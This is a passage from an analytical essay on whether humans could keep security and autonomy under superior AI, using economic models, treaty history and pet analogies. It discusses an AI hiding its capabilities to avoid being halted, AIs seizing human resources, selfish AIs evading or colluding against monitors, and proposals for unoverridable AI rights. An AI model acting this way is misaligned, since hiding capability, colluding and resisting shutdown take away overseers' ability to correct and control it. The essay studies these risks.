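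Grace also concedes a large difference between us and the ants. Ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can, and Grace wonders whether AI will want to trade with ants for longer than with us. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly compares AI to an invasive species because developers design it to do the work humans have traditionally done. Grace adds, more hopefully, that AI could become very powerful well before it runs out of uses for us.

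### When AI does everything more cheaply

Trade could survive even then, for the same reason that a surgeon who types fast still gains by hiring a secretary. Economists call this comparative advantage. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is more efficient at both, but both sides gain if the person swaps a video for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy of making one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

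The example leaves out the energy needed to keep the person alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes, or 8.64 million joules a day. Even if a person could put all of that energy into making cat videos, they would make only 864, while the AI could make 432,000 with the same energy. Comparative advantage shows that both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it does not show that the stronger side does better by trading than by taking what the weaker one lives on.

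Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how useful or dangerous humans would have to be. In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI cares nothing for human welfare. Let D be the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, and C the fraction that humans could destroy in a conflict. Let N be the share of resources that humans need to live as well as they did before AI. The AI will accept a bargain that leaves humans better off than before only if

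D + C > N

N can be small, because AI may make resources more productive. If they become ten times as productive for humans, humans need only a tenth of them to do as well as before, so N is 10%. If D is 8% and C is 5%, their sum exceeds N and a good bargain is possible. Now suppose that robots take over most human work, which cuts D to 1%, and that the AI's output grows tenfold while the damage humans can do stays the same, which cuts C to 0.5%. The sum is then 1.5%, so humans would do as well as before only if resources had become about 67 times as productive for them.

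People may not get a good bargain even when one is possible. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would get if the talks failed. An AI that outbid them for land and energy, or took both, would leave them with less than they had before it arrived. They might then accept a poor offer because refusing it would leave them even worse off.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes a different outcome, in which trade stops without any conflict. In its economic model, much weaker agents don't use what much more powerful ones produce, so they get no benefit from them. The human and AI economies would continue side by side. This might suit many people, provided the AI had no use for anything in the human economy.

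People with nothing worth stealing can still trade their future work. Thompson describes a case, modelled on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa, in which humans produce only enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance for more. If trading is worth 100 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 80, it will pay as long as it values goods delivered later at least 80% as much as goods delivered now. But slave-owners found ways to make people produce a surplus without paying them, and an AI that didn't want human work would not pay for it.

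### Bargaining from weakness

Native Americans could talk, negotiate and keep agreements, and they held land that settlers wanted. *Truth on the Market's Raid or Trade?* describes settlers who arrived with royal charters for land that tribes could credibly claim to control. In a 1994 article, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why the two sides sometimes negotiated over land and sometimes fought. According to The American Conservative, they concluded that the choice depended on the relative costs of each. Better weapons made fighting more likely, and clear, recognised land rights made negotiation more likely.

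In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with tribes than it fought battles with them, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Settlers who wanted to take land by force usually had to fight for it themselves or call on a local militia. The Mexican War of the 1840s brought a standing army, and over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, even though the tribes had not become worse at negotiating. Other things also changed in those years, such as the number of settlers, so the army may not explain all of the shift.

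Force also influenced treaties. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on treaty terms, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the price it paid for Indian land.

Being able to talk would almost certainly help human welfare if the AI cared about us, because people, unlike pugs, could say what was hurting them. It would help our autonomy and security mainly while the AI stood to gain from a deal with us or to lose without one.

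### Who can stop the keeper?

Humans are so nearly equal that enough of them acting together can restrain almost any owner, guardian or official. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. An inspector who comes to take away a starving dog may be no stronger than its owner, but the owner knows that resisting would bring the police.

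Outside restraint on keepers corrects honest mistakes as well as cruelty. A vet can tell a loving owner that a dog is struggling to breathe, and a court can tell a devoted guardian that the ward is ready to go home. Restraint fails most often when the keeper is the highest authority, as when Congress broke its treaty with the Kiowa or ordered the TVA to finish the Tellico Dam.

Sometimes other governments can step in. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, the European powers promised to look after the peoples of central Africa, and they accepted King Leopold II of Belgium as ruler of the Congo. Leopold's agents used killing, mutilation and hostage-taking to make people collect rubber. Reports by the British consul Roger Casement and others caused an outcry. Even with powerful governments behind Leopold's critics, Belgium did not take the colony away from him until 1908, more than 20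 years after the conference.

Under a single superior AI, no court, vet or foreign government could overrule the keeper. This follows from what "superior" means, so we can be as confident of it as of anything in the table. It would greatly reduce human security. Sparrow thinks that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can check it, so on that view people would also lack autonomy. The effect on welfare is less certain, because a wise AI might make few mistakes, but people could not rely on anyone else to correct the ones it did make.

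### If there were several AIs

Several superior AIs could restore some outside restraint, since each would have rivals as strong as itself. Thompson imagines that each AI controls its own territory and that people can move between territories. An AI that took everything would drive its people to a neighbour, so a patient one would take less. People would do worse in this "market for theft", as Thompson calls it, than under a government able to punish the AIs, but better than under one AI with no rivals.

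Being able to leave helps people only if someone else wants them. In Mohseni's model, competing AIs bid the price of human help up to what it is worth. If human cooperation adds 8% to an AI's output, competition could raise the human share to 8%. If it adds nothing, the AIs will offer nothing, however many there are. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may not compete at all.

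Law might protect people who have no work to offer. Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. AIs would need some law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law protected human property, AIs that broke it could put their own property at risk. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that AIs will value a social contract partly because it would protect them from each other.

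But the strong can have a working system of law among themselves that excludes the weak. Dog owners respect one another's property, which includes their dogs. At the Berlin Conference, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African land with no African ruler present. Hanson's argument is more persuasive if AIs adopt human law, which already recognizes humans as owners, than if they write their own.

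Even if the law covered humans, they might still go hungry. Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants, though richer neighbours might outbid those descendants for scarce things such as sea views. Farmland and electricity could become scarce in the same way if AIs wanted them for data centres. People who owned enough farmland would be safe for as long as they kept it, but most people own none.

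Rivalry between AIs also puts pressure on any that are generous to humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AIs that don't make power a priority are likely to lose influence to those that do. Mohseni models this by assuming that AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose that kind AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans and selfish ones leave nothing. Monitors catch 40% of the selfish AIs and confiscate half the resources of each one caught. A selfish AI then loses 20% on average, more than the 10% a kind one gives away, so the selfish AIs die out. If the monitors caught only 10%, the average loss would be 5%, and the selfish AIs would take over.

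The monitors might be AIs from the same population, and the selfish ones might never report anyone. In the 40% case, kindness would then survive only if fewer than half of the AIs were selfish at the start. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside that population, though humans may not be able to tell which AIs are selfish.

Humans would probably be more secure under several AIs than under one, as long as the AIs needed humans or were bound by a law that included humans. If neither condition held, the advantage would be small, and a war between AIs could leave humans much worse off.

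### Terms set before the AI takes charge

Humans will make the AI, whereas no dog or child designed its keeper. This gives humans a chance to set terms while they are still the stronger side. Adults who expect to develop dementia sometimes do something similar by choosing who will later manage their money. This preserves some of their autonomy, because their choice still counts after they can no longer make new ones. But they often choose a son or daughter, and some sons and daughters steal from their parents. Making the AI will improve humans' security only if it gives them some lasting influence over what the AI does.

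The legal scholar Peter Salib argues on the podcast AXRP (2025) that AIs would be less likely to attack humanity if they had rights to make contracts, own property and sue people. Trade would then offer them a safer way to get what they want. But as Mohseni points out, Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might not need anything from humans. Giving AIs these rights is therefore more promising for the period before an AI becomes superior.

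Proposals also differ on how much humans should give up. *Against Coercion* would let an AI own its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, and the computing power it runs on. These rights would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) also supports rights for AI, but argues that people could still switch off a dangerous AI, because human rights often conflict too and the legal system has ways to resolve this. The second position seems safer for humans, since a right they could never override would remove one of their few means of control. But an AI might trust that arrangement less because humans could override its rights.

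Mohseni argues that humans should bind an AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because anything they negotiate later will reflect its greater strength. Both sides could gain, since people who trusted the agreement would let development continue. But if people plan to halt any AI that becomes too capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide what it can do, and people could miss the moment when they should have insisted on terms. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that cares about humans has this reason to hide, as long as it would rather not be halted.

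An agreement also has to survive the change in power, and the Kiowa's treaty shows that clear terms are not enough. A superior AI would be bound by an agreement only if another AI enforced it or its own motives led it to comply. Setting terms in advance could make humans much more secure, but only if developers learn to build motives that last.

### If capability does not bring power

An AI that was better than people at everything might still be unable to decide how the world is run, in which case it would not be a keeper. In Thompson's simplest case, an AI wants zinc that humans own and cares nothing for human welfare. It still buys the zinc if humans would punish theft. They will do so if they would lose less by punishing the AI than by accepting the theft.

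In Mohseni's inequality, the AI's capability has no direct effect on D, the part of its output that depends on humans. A very capable AI would still have to give people a reason to keep working if it relied on them to make its chips and run its power stations, whereas a less capable one with enough robots would not. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of an AI's labour, chips and electricity still requires humans, as well as how capable it is.

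If the AI depended on some people, that would not protect everyone. If it could buy the same help from several groups, those groups would undercut each other until none gained anything from helping. A small group of people who controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere, such as the most advanced chips, could do very well. Everyone else would then have that group as their keepers and would depend on how it treated them.

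Humans could also lose their power over an AI that never became any cleverer. Suppose an AI's misbehaviour costs a country 3% of its income, and shutting the AI down would cost 1%. The government can credibly threaten to shut it down. If the country's hospitals, banks and farms then come to rely on the AI, shutting it down might cost 30%, and the government would probably put up with the misbehaviour.
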